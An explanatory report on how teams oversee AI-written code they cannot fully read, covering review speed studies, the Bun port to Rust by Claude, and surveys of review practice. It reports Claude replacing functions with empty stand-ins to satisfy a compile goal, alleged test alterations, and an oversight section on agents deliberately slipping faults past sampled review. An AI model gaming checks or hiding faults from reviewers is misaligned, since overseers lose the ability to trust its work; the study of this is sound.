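# Human oversight of AI-written code when people cannot review all of it

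## What code review checks, and why people cannot read everything

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. Software teams have relied on this since at least the 1970s, but it works only if people write code slowly enough for others to read it. Coding agents can write code faster than people can read it. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase (all the files that make up a program), edits files, runs commands and tests, and proposes finished changes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that the volume of code from these agents "quickly exceeds the limits of thorough human oversight".

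As partial remedies, teams have had other AI systems review the code, or had the agent ask the person clarifying questions before or while it builds. Knowing how a change gets into a program helps explain why these remedies address different failures.

### From proposal to merge

Programmers seldom edit the shared copy of a program directly. They work on their own copy, and when a change is ready, they open a pull request (PR), which is a proposed set of code changes. Colleagues see it as a diff, a list of removed and added lines. If the team accepts the change, someone merges it into the shared codebase, and it eventually goes out to users.

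A proposed change usually goes through two kinds of check before it is merged. Tests are small programs that run the main program on a chosen input and compare the result with an expected answer. A large project may have tens of thousands of them, and its servers rerun them whenever somebody proposes a change. Human review is slower and less exact. One or two colleagues read the diff, comment on anything that looks wrong, and approve the change or send it back. They may notice a case that nobody thought to test, a security hole, or a design that will be hard to maintain. When a fault gets past both checks, the team may have to revert the change, which means undoing it with a later one. If the fault causes a failure in software that people are already using, engineers call that a production incident.

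### Working code and wanted code

Reviewers have to check whether the code works as written and whether it is what the person wanted. Code can work and still be very different from what the person had in mind.

Suppose a shop owner types a request to a coding agent: give 10% off orders over $100. The agent produces this function.

```python
def price_after_discount(total):
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.90
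    return total
```

The code charges 90% of the price for orders over $100 and the full price otherwise. The agent also writes two tests, which check that an $80 order still costs $80 and that a $200 order costs $180. Both pass. A colleague compares the code with the request, sees that they match, and approves the PR.

The owner, however, meant 10% off the part of the order above $100. A $200 order should have cost $190, and the shop loses $10 on each one. The code has no bug in the ordinary sense, and the tests cannot reveal the mistake because they were based on the same reading of the request as the function. A careful reviewer might notice that a $101 order costs $90.90, less than a $95 order, and ask whether the owner intended that. But many real shops offer discounts with this jump, so a reviewer has no strong reason to object.

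The design intent is what the owner wants the software to do and how it should be built, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The request was an underspecified task because it left out the information needed to tell the result the owner wanted from another plausible one. A specification (a written statement of required behaviour) would have supplied that information. One line giving the price of a $200 order as $190 is enough for a test to fail or a reviewer to object if the code produces a different price.

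A reviewer can check intent to the extent that somebody has recorded it. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) described a formal review procedure in which teams at IBM met to go through code line by line, with the design documents in front of them. Fagan counted any departure from the specification as an error, as well as any malfunction. A person who types one sentence to an agent usually hasn't written a specification that a reviewer could check the code against.

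### Counting what a reviewer catches

Precision and recall measure how well a reviewer, human or AI, finds faults. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real faults, and recall is the share of real faults that the reviewer reports. For example, if a change contains ten real faults and a reviewer reports six of them along with two false alarms, precision is six out of eight, or 75%, and recall is six out of ten, or 60%.

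A reviewer can easily raise either precision or recall while lowering the other. A more suspicious reviewer might report thirty problems in the same change and catch nine of the ten faults. Recall would rise to 90%, but precision would drop to 30%, and the author would have to work through 21 false alarms. This reviewer may be the worse one if people are already short of time.

Recall is also much harder to measure, because outside a made-up example nobody knows the full number of faults. The usual workaround is to wait and count the faults that turn up later. Fagan did this for a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, and inspection accounted for 82% of all the errors that anyone found, including those found in later testing and six months of use. That figure leaves out errors nobody noticed, so it somewhat overstates the share that inspection caught. And the discount function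 would score perfectly on both measures if the list of real faults held only bugs. High recall is therefore little evidence that reviewers catch departures from what the owner wanted, unless whoever compiled the list knew what that was.

### How fast people can read

The usual rule of thumb is that a reviewer can carefully read a few hundred lines of code an hour. Its best-known source is a study of Cisco's teleconferencing software, summarised in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. In the ten months to May 2006, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. They found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review covered more than 200 lines, and fewer again when they read quickly. The article sets the limit at 400 to 500 lines an hour, in sittings of no more than 60 to 90 minutes. It suggests that a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000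 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

This evidence is old, and the analysis came from Smart Bear, which had an interest in the result because it made the review tool that Cisco used. The finding is also a correlation. Developers may skim code that is simple and mostly correct, in which case fast reviews find few defects partly because the code contains few. Cisco's developers also did not keep to the limit. Their 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines each.

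Other sources also favour slow review, though, and several give stricter limits. For systems programs, which run close to the machine, Fagan planned on a whole team covering 150 lines an hour in a meeting. Review of the simpler Aetna program went at 539 lines an hour. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, 371 and 246 of them, while adjusting for the ability of the developers. It recommended 200 lines an hour or less, a pace at which individual reviewers found more than half of the defects. Careful reading at half the Cisco speed may therefore still miss a large minority of defects. Full human review never guaranteed that every defect would be found, and it would be unfair to require that of its replacements.

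Better tools may have raised these rates since, but hardly by enough to matter. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) says of her own team at Google that an agent can produce a thousand lines in a morning. One of her pull requests grew so large that no single reviewer could grasp it. When the team split it into pieces, the pieces blocked one another, and by the end of the week the main copy of the program was broken. She also describes developers who faced a constant stream of small approvals and began clicking "Approve" by reflex. Her account covers one team and includes no measurements, but it describes a failure that reading rates alone would not predict, in which people keep approving after they have stopped reading.

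Her team now attaches an AI-written guide to every pull request that summarises the change, lists what it might break and assesses the risk. In about 15% of the reviews in the Cisco study, the author had annotated the code beforehand, and those reviews found hardly any defects. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the annotations, or the annotations had led reviewers to check only what the author pointed at. Smart Bear read through 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation. An AI-written guide probably would not have the same benefit, because the benefit came from authors rethinking their own work.

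### Oversight without full checking

AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising work that people cannot check in full. The work may be too difficult for the supervisor to judge, or there may be too much of it. With code, the problem is more often volume, since a competent programmer could follow almost any single function that an agent writes, given the time.

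The risk from unread code depends partly on whether the agent introduces faults by mistake or on purpose. Trębacz and colleagues warn that AI-written code might introduce severe bugs and vulnerabilities "whether accidentally or intentionally", and the two cases call for different defences. If a team reads a random tenth of an agent's output, and the agent's mistakes are honest and scattered, the sample gives a fair idea of how many remain in the rest. A clean sample then suggests that there are few. But an agent that inserts a single fault on purpose needs only that one to go unnoticed. A random tenth would miss it nine times in ten, and reviewers would miss it more often if the agent could predict which files they tend to read. Most of the available evidence on reviewing AI-written code concerns honest mistakes. Good results there are useful, but they don't establish that the same checks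 would stop an agent that was trying to get past them.

### The Bun port

The translation of Bun into the programming language Rust is a large-scale example of what can substitute for reading code. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner created it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves once the program has finished with it. Mistakes in doing this kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. In May 2026, Sumner had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translate all of Bun, 535,496 lines of Zig excluding comments, into Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the project in unusual detail, but Sumner is an interested party because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him.

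At 400 lines an hour, reading 535,496 lines takes about 1,339 hours, or 33 forty-hour weeks. The real task was bigger, since the Rust version came to roughly 780,000 lines by July, which would take about 1,950 hours to read. A reviewer reading day and night for all 11 days would have covered about 105,600 lines. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so keeping pace would have taken about 195 people reading in parallel.

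Several other checks replaced a full reading of the code. The most important was Bun's existing test suite, which its developers had written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so that it could test the Rust version as easily as the Zig one. On one platform, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run, was another check. At one stage it rejected the new code with about 16,000 errors, and Claude worked through them.

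AI reviewers also examined every change. For each copy of Claude that wrote code, at least two more reviewed it, with instructions to assume that the code was wrong and find out how. In the set-up that Sumner illustrates, they saw the diff but none of the author's reasoning, which guards against the lulling effect that worried Smart Bear. They caught faults that the compiler had let through. In one, the new code passed a block of memory to an outside library, then freed the block while the library still needed it. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it a second time.

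Sumner focused mostly on the process. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tested them on three files before having Claude translate all 1,448, and watched the output for problems for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions and had Claude redo the code. He says he also read "a lot of the code" side by side with the original, though he doesn't say how much, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies.

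In one failure, Claude followed Sumner's instruction but missed its intent. Sumner wanted every part of the program to compile. Claude began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which do compile, and adding long comments to justify its workarounds. The instruction was underspecified in the same way as the shop owner's, and the compiler could not have detected the problem. Sumner spotted it because he was watching, and he added a rule telling the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

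By 8 July he had counted 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer did, all of them since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, programmers often write assertions, which are lines that check that something is true. In Bun's Zig code, anything inside an assertion always ran, but the Rust equivalent is removed from the version that users receive. One assertion also contained code that the program needed, so its removal broke a feature that refreshes web pages during development in certain cases, although the feature still worked in the developers' own test builds. A person or an AI reviewer comparing the two nearly identical lines would not easily notice the problem.

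Another regression is harder to excuse. Claude had written 64 where the original had 2,048, with a comment calling the number a stand-in until a later phase. This cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects ran into the limit. By Sumner's account, two AI reviewers examined every line, so either they failed to report the comment or nobody acted on their report.

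Nineteen is a small number of faults for a program of this size, but it counts only those people had noticed by July. Anthropic's Claude Code had been running on the Rust version since 17 June, which is a serious trial, but *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the general release only on 20 August, so the July figure leaves out any faults the wider public found. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported critics' complaints that the project had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says the project skipped or deleted no tests, which doesn't quite answer a complaint about altered ones. Some alterations would be proper. He describes one test that expected Bun to give up on a very deeply nested file and failed because the Rust version could handle it. Somebody has to read the test to tell whether an alteration is harmless or hides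 a fault.

The developer Tero Piirainen is more hostile. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, written shortly before the release, he describes the project as a trial of AI agents with a human "mostly directing rather than reading". He reports more than 5,000 open pull requests and, in one month, 15,800 commits (saved sets of changes) from the project's automated account, compared with 790 from Sumner. Commits are a poor measure of how much code a machine wrote, since one may contain a single line, while one during the port added 137,576 lines. But Piirainen also quotes Sumner as saying that "most of Bun's PRs come from Claude prompting Claude", and the two seem to agree on this.

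Even if the port is judged a success, it was a favourable case. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, names some of the conditions behind it: an extremely robust test suite, a motivated engineer who knew the codebase very well, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing the outcome (the bill would have been around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices). A more important advantage was that the old program already defined most of what the new one should do. Sumner wanted the new Bun to behave like the old one, so he, a test or an AI reviewer could check almost any piece of Rust against the Zig code. The regressions were recognisable as faults for the same reason. A company that doubles its output of new features has no earlier version to compare them with, and neither did the shop owner, who alone knew what her discount was supposed to be.

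## A company that doubled its code output, and what happened to human review

The Bun port was a single project with a clear end. When a whole company uses coding agents to add features, the PRs keep coming, and somebody has to decide every day which to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers one such company from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of PRs carrying the company's label for AI-written changes rose from almost zero to about 90%.

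The company, which is anonymous under its agreement with He and colleagues, sells an online customer support platform to businesses. It has several hundred engineers, and its codebase grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines during the study. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for two commercial coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and did not limit how much anyone used them. It gave the researchers its records but took no part in the analysis.

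### How much of the increase came from AI

The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 PRs, and include logs of when each developer used the tools. He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record. Comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already opening far more PRs than other developers before they started using AI.

Suppose a developer opens 20 PRs a month before using AI and 26 after (a 30% rise). Over the same months, colleagues whose use of AI did not change go from 20 to 22 (a 10% rise). The developer would probably have opened about 10% more PRs anyway, so the effect of AI is 1.3 divided by 1.1, or about 18%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. This version is "staggered" because developers started using AI in different months, which helps to separate the effect of the tools from events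 that affected everyone at once, such as a holiday or a reorganisation. The June 2025 target also affected everyone at once, so the method cannot isolate its direct effect.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 PRs a month between January and April 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. He et al. attribute only part of this increase to AI. After removing company-wide changes in each month, they estimate that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied a developer's PRs by about 1.5. The gain was about 12% when a developer first used the tools and grew with use.

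The size of the effect is uncertain. Averaged over all the months after adoption, the estimates range from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the two lowest are not statistically significant. Developers also chose when to start, and some may have started just as they were getting busier for other reasons. Their output was flat in the months beforehand, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

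Whatever the cause, reviewers had more PRs to deal with. The median PR also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces to raise the count. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports a similar increase in DX data, from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026. DX sells software for measuring engineering teams.

### Twice the load, the same number of comments

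The company's total number of PRs grew by a factor of 3.1 between early 2025 and April 2026. PRs per developer grew by a factor of 2.09, and the company had about 1.5 times as many active developers (3.1 divided by 2.09). The number of reviewers also grew by a factor of 1.5, keeping pace with the number of developers, but each reviewer's load doubled because each developer was producing twice as much.

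Human review did not keep pace with the increase in code. The share of PRs with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%, overtaking human review within months of the June target. He and colleagues classified human reviews as substantive if they included at least one written comment and as silent approvals if they had none. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% of PRs to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about half of PRs.

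Because the total number of PRs tripled, the number of reviews can rise even if their share falls. The table below converts the shares into counts, starting from 100 PRs in early 2025, which would have become 310 by April 2026.

| | Share at start | Share at end | Count at start | Count at end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All PRs | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| Substantive human review | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
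| Silent approval only | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| AI review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 | 14 times |

These counts assume that the starting shares describe the same months as the 3.1 figure, January to April 2025, but He and colleagues do not say whether they do. If the shares date from an earlier time when the company opened fewer PRs, the true growth in every row would be larger. The ninefold rise is especially sensitive to error in the starting share because that share is so small. If 14% of PRs had gone without human review at the start, rather than 11%, the rise would have been sevenfold. The growth in substantive review also depends on the starting month. Among merged PRs, its share peaked at about 48% before the target, and measured from that peak the number grew only about 1.4 times.

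A separate count of reviews per person supports the general picture, however. In the table, substantive reviews grew by a factor of 1.7 and the number of reviewers by 1.5, which implies that each reviewer commented on only slightly more PRs than before, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. When He and colleagues counted reviews per person, they found that the median reviewer commented on about three PRs a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

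Each person at the company gave about as much written feedback as before, but most of the additional code got either an approval without comments or no human review.

A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, or may have had nothing to add because an AI reviewer had already raised the obvious points. The company's records include the time of each approval but not how long the reviewer spent reading. Still, the median stayed at three commented reviews a month while the number of PRs tripled, which looks more like a limit on people's attention than a sign that the code needed fewer comments.

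The changes that people skipped were also probably not all trivial. In early 2025, 31% of PRs changed ten lines or fewer, so the 11% without human review could all have been that small. By April 2026, only 22% of PRs were that small, while 32% had no human review. Even if none of the small PRs had human review, about a tenth of all PRs were larger and had none either. The company also deployed every PR automatically, so after any human review, nobody would look at the change again before customers used it.

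AI may have reviewed most of the PRs that people skipped, but not necessarily all of them. At the end of the study, 16% of PRs had no AI review. The share with no review of either kind could be anywhere from zero to 16%, depending on how much that group overlapped with the 32% that had no human review. The 84% figure measures only the share of PRs that AI reviewers examined, not how many faults they found or how many false alarms they raised.

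### Whether people could have kept up

The paper's title implies that people could not have reviewed everything, but a rough calculation suggests that this is only partly true. The average developer changed 5,246 lines a month before the target and 12,505 in April 2026. At the 400 lines an hour that the Cisco study recommended, reading one developer's output would have taken 13 hours a month before the target and 31 hours in April 2026. At the 200 lines an hour that Kemerer and Paulk recommended, it would have taken 26 and 63 hours. If each developer read one colleague's output, careful reading would have taken between a fifth and two-fifths of a 160-hour working month in April 2026.

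This probably overstates the work, because some of the changed lines would have been routine or machine-generated code that nobody needs to study. People at the company could have read nearly everything, but they would have had to give up much of the time that AI had saved them. The company's target gave them little reason to do so, since a PR counted toward the total once it was merged, however closely anyone had read it.

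Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, nine in ten PRs that received substantive review went from first commit to merge within about 63 hours. That figure rose to about 114 hours at its worst in 2025 and was still about 73 in 2026. Across all PRs, the same measure peaked near 66 hours and then improved in early 2026. Because substantively reviewed PRs never regained their earlier speed, He and colleagues attribute the overall improvement to the growing number of PRs that skipped substantive review. The overall figure alone could therefore give the false impression that the bottleneck had cleared.

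He and colleagues compared AI-written PRs with other PRs by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merge and attracted about 9% more human comments. They did not go through more rounds of revision, though, which one would expect if reviewers had kept finding faults that the author had to fix. He and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reviewers engaged more with AI-written code. That may be so, but the 20% is elapsed time, including any hours the PR spent waiting for a busy colleague. Late in the study, the company began letting AI reviewers approve some PRs automatically, which shortened the wait for many of them, so the delay for PRs that still depended on a person was probably longer than 20%.

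PRs labeled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as comparable unlabeled PRs. People apparently didn't choose to review or skip code because AI had written it. Human review coverage fell for code in general.

### What a flat revert rate can show

The share of PRs that were reverts stayed about flat, which He and colleagues treat as evidence against an acute collapse in quality. That seems reasonable, because if the unreviewed code had been much worse than what came before, the company should have had to revert more of it. Badly broken code would have been hard to ignore in a product that businesses use every day. But the unreviewed code could still have done a good deal of harm without raising the revert rate.

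For one thing, with 3.1 times as many PRs, a flat revert rate means about three times as many reverts, and customers are affected by the number of failures rather than the number per PR. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* gives counts of production incidents, which He and colleagues did not have. Honeycomb, which makes tools for monitoring live software, also set out to double its productivity with AI. By early 2026, its PR throughput was about 2.5 times its earlier level. It had about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024, then 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second.

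In the first of those 2026 quarters, incidents rose to 1.7 times their 2024 level, growing more slowly than PRs. In the next quarter they reached 2.9 times that level, although throughput had barely changed. Over the half-year, incidents per PR stayed close to their old level, but engineers had to deal with 85 incidents, compared with 37 at the 2024 rate. Honeycomb attributes the increase to the larger number of changes and doesn't try to isolate the effect of AI. It reports no spectacular failures, which it credits to safeguards such as feature flags, which let engineers turn off a new feature without removing its code.

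Reverting is also only one way to deal with a fault. A team reverts a PR when somebody has noticed a problem, traced it to that PR and decided that undoing the PR is easier than repairing it. Coding agents make repairs easier, so developers may now ask an agent to patch a faulty change that they would once have reverted.

Some of the company's figures fit this possibility. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer opened 1.8 times as many PRs as before, including 2.6 times as many bug fixes, 2.1 times as many new features and 1.4 times as many reverts. They take the growth in fixes and features as evidence that developers were doing real work to meet the target rather than padding the count with routine changes. The growth in fixes could also mean that there were more bugs to fix, or developers may have used agents to clear a backlog of old bugs, which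 would be an improvement. He and colleagues sorted the PRs by title and branch name, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, and a third of the PRs fitted none of their categories.

Among PRs by the same developer in the same month, AI-labelled PRs were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are PRs that undo earlier work. This mostly indicates that developers seldom used AI to create reverts, which is unsurprising because GitHub, where the company keeps its code, has a button for creating them. It does not show that developers undid AI-written code less often, because the measure does not track which PRs were later undone.

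He and colleagues also tested whether developers had to fix AI-written code more often. They checked whether each merged PR's author opened a bug-fix PR in the same repository (a store of code for one project or part of one) within seven days. Authors did so 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-labelled PR. But developers with AI-labelled PRs were busier in general, and they also opened a new-feature PR 4.8 points more often, which has no obvious connection with faults. The difference between the two increases is about half a point or less and could easily be chance.

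This test is sensible but imprecise. Authors opened a fix within a week of about 45% of all PRs, and many of those fixes must have been unrelated to the original PR, so a modest rise in faulty code could go unnoticed. The test also misses faults that a colleague fixed and faults that took more than two weeks to appear, the longest period that He and colleagues examined.

A more basic gap in the evidence is that He and colleagues did not compare the PRs that skipped human review with the PRs that people reviewed. They compared AI-labelled code with other code, and the company before the target with the company after it. The flat rates therefore don't show that the missing reviews would have caught nothing, or that AI reviewers caught the same faults. Even a direct comparison could mislead, because a sensible company would let its safest changes skip human review first.

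The same problem affects the AI label. Developers may have given agents the easier and safer jobs, in which case AI-written PRs would look good for reasons unrelated to the quality of AI code. He et al. did not control how the company applied the label, which did not always match the usage logs. Of the 113 developers who never used AI according to the logs, 36 had opened at least one PR with the label. At Honeycomb, by contrast, one of the heaviest users of Claude Code had no AI-labelled changes, because that person had turned off the setting that adds the label.

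Finally, the study ended too early to detect damage that appears slowly. The share of AI-labelled PRs rose most steeply after November 2025, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old when the data ended in April 2026. If an agent duplicates an existing function or produces a design that no one at the company understands, the problems appear later, when somebody has to change the code. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems. The shop owner's discount function would also have looked like a success, because nobody would revert or fix it until she noticed the loss.

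### Why the company is not an average one

Few companies have doubled their code output. DX's *AI productivity gains* describes a study of more than 400 engineering organisations over 16 months, in which AI tool use rose by 65% on average and median PR throughput rose by just under 8%. Most organisations gained between 5% and 15%. DX has a commercial interest in the subject, but some bias in its data would not explain such a large gap between these gains and a doubling.

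The company in the study was well placed to benefit from AI. It placed no cap on spending, and its monthly Claude Code bill rose from $42 to $856 per active developer between July 2025 and April 2026. It also had many new repositories. In those created since 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44%, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. A bank whose programs date from the 1990s would probably see a smaller gain. He and colleagues therefore suggest treating their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

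Reviewers should face less pressure at companies where code output grew less. A team that opens 8% more PRs can review them with a little more time, and may never have to choose which changes to leave unread. But a company's average can hide heavier pressure on individual teams, particularly those that work mostly on new code.

The company's review rules also affected the outcome. Even before the target, the company allowed some PRs to go out without human review, and it later let AI reviewers approve changes by themselves. A company that required human approval for every PR could not have had the same fall in coverage, although it might have had longer queues or more silent approvals. Since the same rules applied to everyone, He and colleagues could not estimate how much difference the rules made. They recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any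 output target, and decide in advance which changes an AI reviewer may approve alone.

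## How people review agent-written code in public repositories and at work

He and colleagues needed a company's cooperation to see how its engineers reviewed code. On GitHub, anyone can read an open-source project's review history, including the comments on every PR. Several research teams have used these histories to measure how much attention people give agent-written code.

### What the public record shows

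*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had comments only from AI reviewers. A person took a visible part in the remaining 16%.

These figures probably understate how often people looked at the code. Duma and colleagues could count only what reviewers wrote, so a PR that a maintainer (someone who looks after an open-source project) read closely and merged without commenting counts as unreviewed. The undercount can be large. By April 2026, people at the company that doubled its output commented in writing on fewer than a third of the PRs they reviewed.

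The low figure also seems to be due more to the projects than to AI authorship. Duma and colleagues compared agent PRs with human PRs in the same repositories and found that people took part in reviewing 30% of the agent PRs and 31% of the human ones. In the repositories outside this comparison, people took part in reviewing only about 10% of agent PRs, which pulled the overall figure down.

The content of people's comments differed more. Duma and colleagues used text-matching rules to sort human comments into commands that steer an AI agent, messages to automated checks, and everything else. They checked 800 comments by hand and found that the rules had sorted 96.5% of them correctly. Their counts for the shared repositories, converted to comments per 100 PRs, are as follows.

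| | Agent PRs | Human PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of PRs | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Human comments per 100 PRs | 66 | 79 |
| Steering an AI agent | 17 | 1 |
| Dealing with automated checks | 6 | 4 |
| Everything else | 43 | 74 |

About 26% of the human comments on agent PRs were steering, compared with 1.6% on human PRs. Some steering comments involve judging the code. A developer who tells the agent to handle an empty shopping basket has probably found a fault in the code, whereas one who types "fix the tests" may have seen only that the tests failed. But even if every steering comment counts as a judgement, agent PRs received 60 such comments per 100 PRs, compared with 75 for human PRs. The last row overcounts judgements for both groups because it includes remarks such as "thanks". Duma and colleagues also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the PRs, so the gap may exist partly because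 agents had simpler tasks.

The person who steers the agent is often the only one who checks its work. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes Maliha Raida and Daqing Hou's study of 25,264 agent PRs. In 78.9% of them, a single developer both reviewed the agent's code and made any corrections. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the developer who had invoked the agent was the only one to examine 40.1% of agent PRs. The comparable share for human PRs was 21.5%.

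A developer who invokes an agent is well placed to check the design intent because they supplied it. If the shop owner could read code, she would be the best person to notice that the discount was wrong. But she would be a poor judge of things she hadn't considered when she wrote the request, and a colleague could help with those. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent PRs get independent review more often than human PRs if the developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer, but less often if that developer counts as the author.

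Review practice may have changed quickly. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the share of merged agent PRs with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human PRs. Duma and colleagues used data from 2025, so their figures may describe the earlier period, when human review was less common. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this trend with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more agent code and commented on it less over time. Both findings could be true if more projects began to require a human reviewer while individual reviewers became less attentive.

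### Who does the extra work

Review histories don't record how long a reviewer spent on a PR or why they gave up on it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers directly in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn and by emailing developers from public projects. About 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written PRs.

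A similar share, 78%, said they had more PRs to review since AI-written ones became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Rahman and colleagues argue that part of the burden comes from what they call reviewability debt, the work left to a reviewer when a PR looks complete but nobody has explained why the change is needed, tested it properly or agreed to maintain it. Someone who spends two days writing a change by hand usually settles some of these questions along the way, but an agent can produce the code and a fluent description without anybody having thought about them. Among the 128 respondents who discussed this imbalance between submitters' and reviewers' effort in enough detail to classify, 43% described strain or frustration over work that submitters had passed on to them. One complained that saving the author ten minutes could take the reviewer an hour.

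Respondents were also less willing to accept AI-written code without an explanation. Rahman and colleagues asked whether they would accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automatic tests. For refactoring (rewriting code without changing what it does), 52% were likely to accept a human's change and only 20% an AI's. For documentation, the figures were 85% and 67%. Few would accept unexplained security-sensitive code from either a human (8%) or an AI (5%), so the gap there was small. The survey always asked about human code first and put more stress on explanation when it asked about AI code, so Rahman and colleagues treat these gaps as upper bounds.

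Many reviewers now set conditions before they start. Two-thirds of respondents wanted the tests to pass first, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. If a newcomer's PR looked like unedited AI output, only 13% would simply close it, while 56% would ask the newcomer to show they understood the change. Some respondents said they had stopped writing long, educational comments on such PRs, so newcomers may learn less from reviews. These are stated intentions, however, and people with strong feelings about AI-written code were probably more likely to answer the survey.

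### Manual review without full understanding

*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say ...* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. LeadDev, a publisher and events company for engineering managers, ran the survey. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored it and would benefit if readers concluded that people cannot handle code review alone.

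In the survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. If the same people answered both questions, at least 51% reported both manual review and incomplete understanding (82 plus 58 plus 11, minus 100).

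The two answers are compatible because a company can require someone to approve every PR, and can easily confirm that they did, without knowing whether they understood it. A reviewer who reads the agent's summary, sees that the tests passed and skims the diff has reviewed the change manually and probably knows what it is for, but may still miss a fault in a detail. In the Bun port, for example, a reviewer could have understood what the table of file names was for and still missed that it was too small.

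Agarwal and colleagues suggest why reviewers settle for this. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and forum threads, had a language model label the content of 3,100 of them, and built a theory from the results largely by hand. According to the theory, reviewers skim when they have too many PRs. Agent code also tends to look tidy, without the sloppiness that might make a reviewer suspicious. And a reviewer who finds something odd usually cannot ask a human author why it is there, so they have to work out the reason or trust that there is one. These explanations are plausible, but they rest on what practitioners say online, and the researchers present them as hypotheses to test.

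In a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, only 48% said they always verify AI-generated code before committing it. This is compatible with LeadDev's 82%, since LeadDev asked about reviewing "most or all" code before merging. But it suggests that the colleague who reviews a PR may sometimes be the first person to check the code.

Shallow reading would matter less if reviewers knew which changes need closer scrutiny, but in Kerner's account of the LeadDev results, 68% of respondents said reviewers do not consistently know this. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the system's design and how far damage from a fault could spread.

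### Accountability for unread code

LeadDev also asked who is accountable for how code behaves in live use when one AI agent writes it, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. The scenario is realistic, since 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The most common answer, chosen by only 48%, was the person who requested the change. The person who approved the change was chosen by 14%. Nobody has to approve the code itself in this scenario, so these respondents may have meant whoever allowed the system to merge code automatically.

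There is a good case for holding the requester accountable, since they know what the change is for and can often decide how much checking to ask for. But being accountable for a fault doesn't help someone find it. The shop owner would bear the loss from her discount function whether or not she was formally responsible, and she could not have found the mistake by reading code she doesn't understand.

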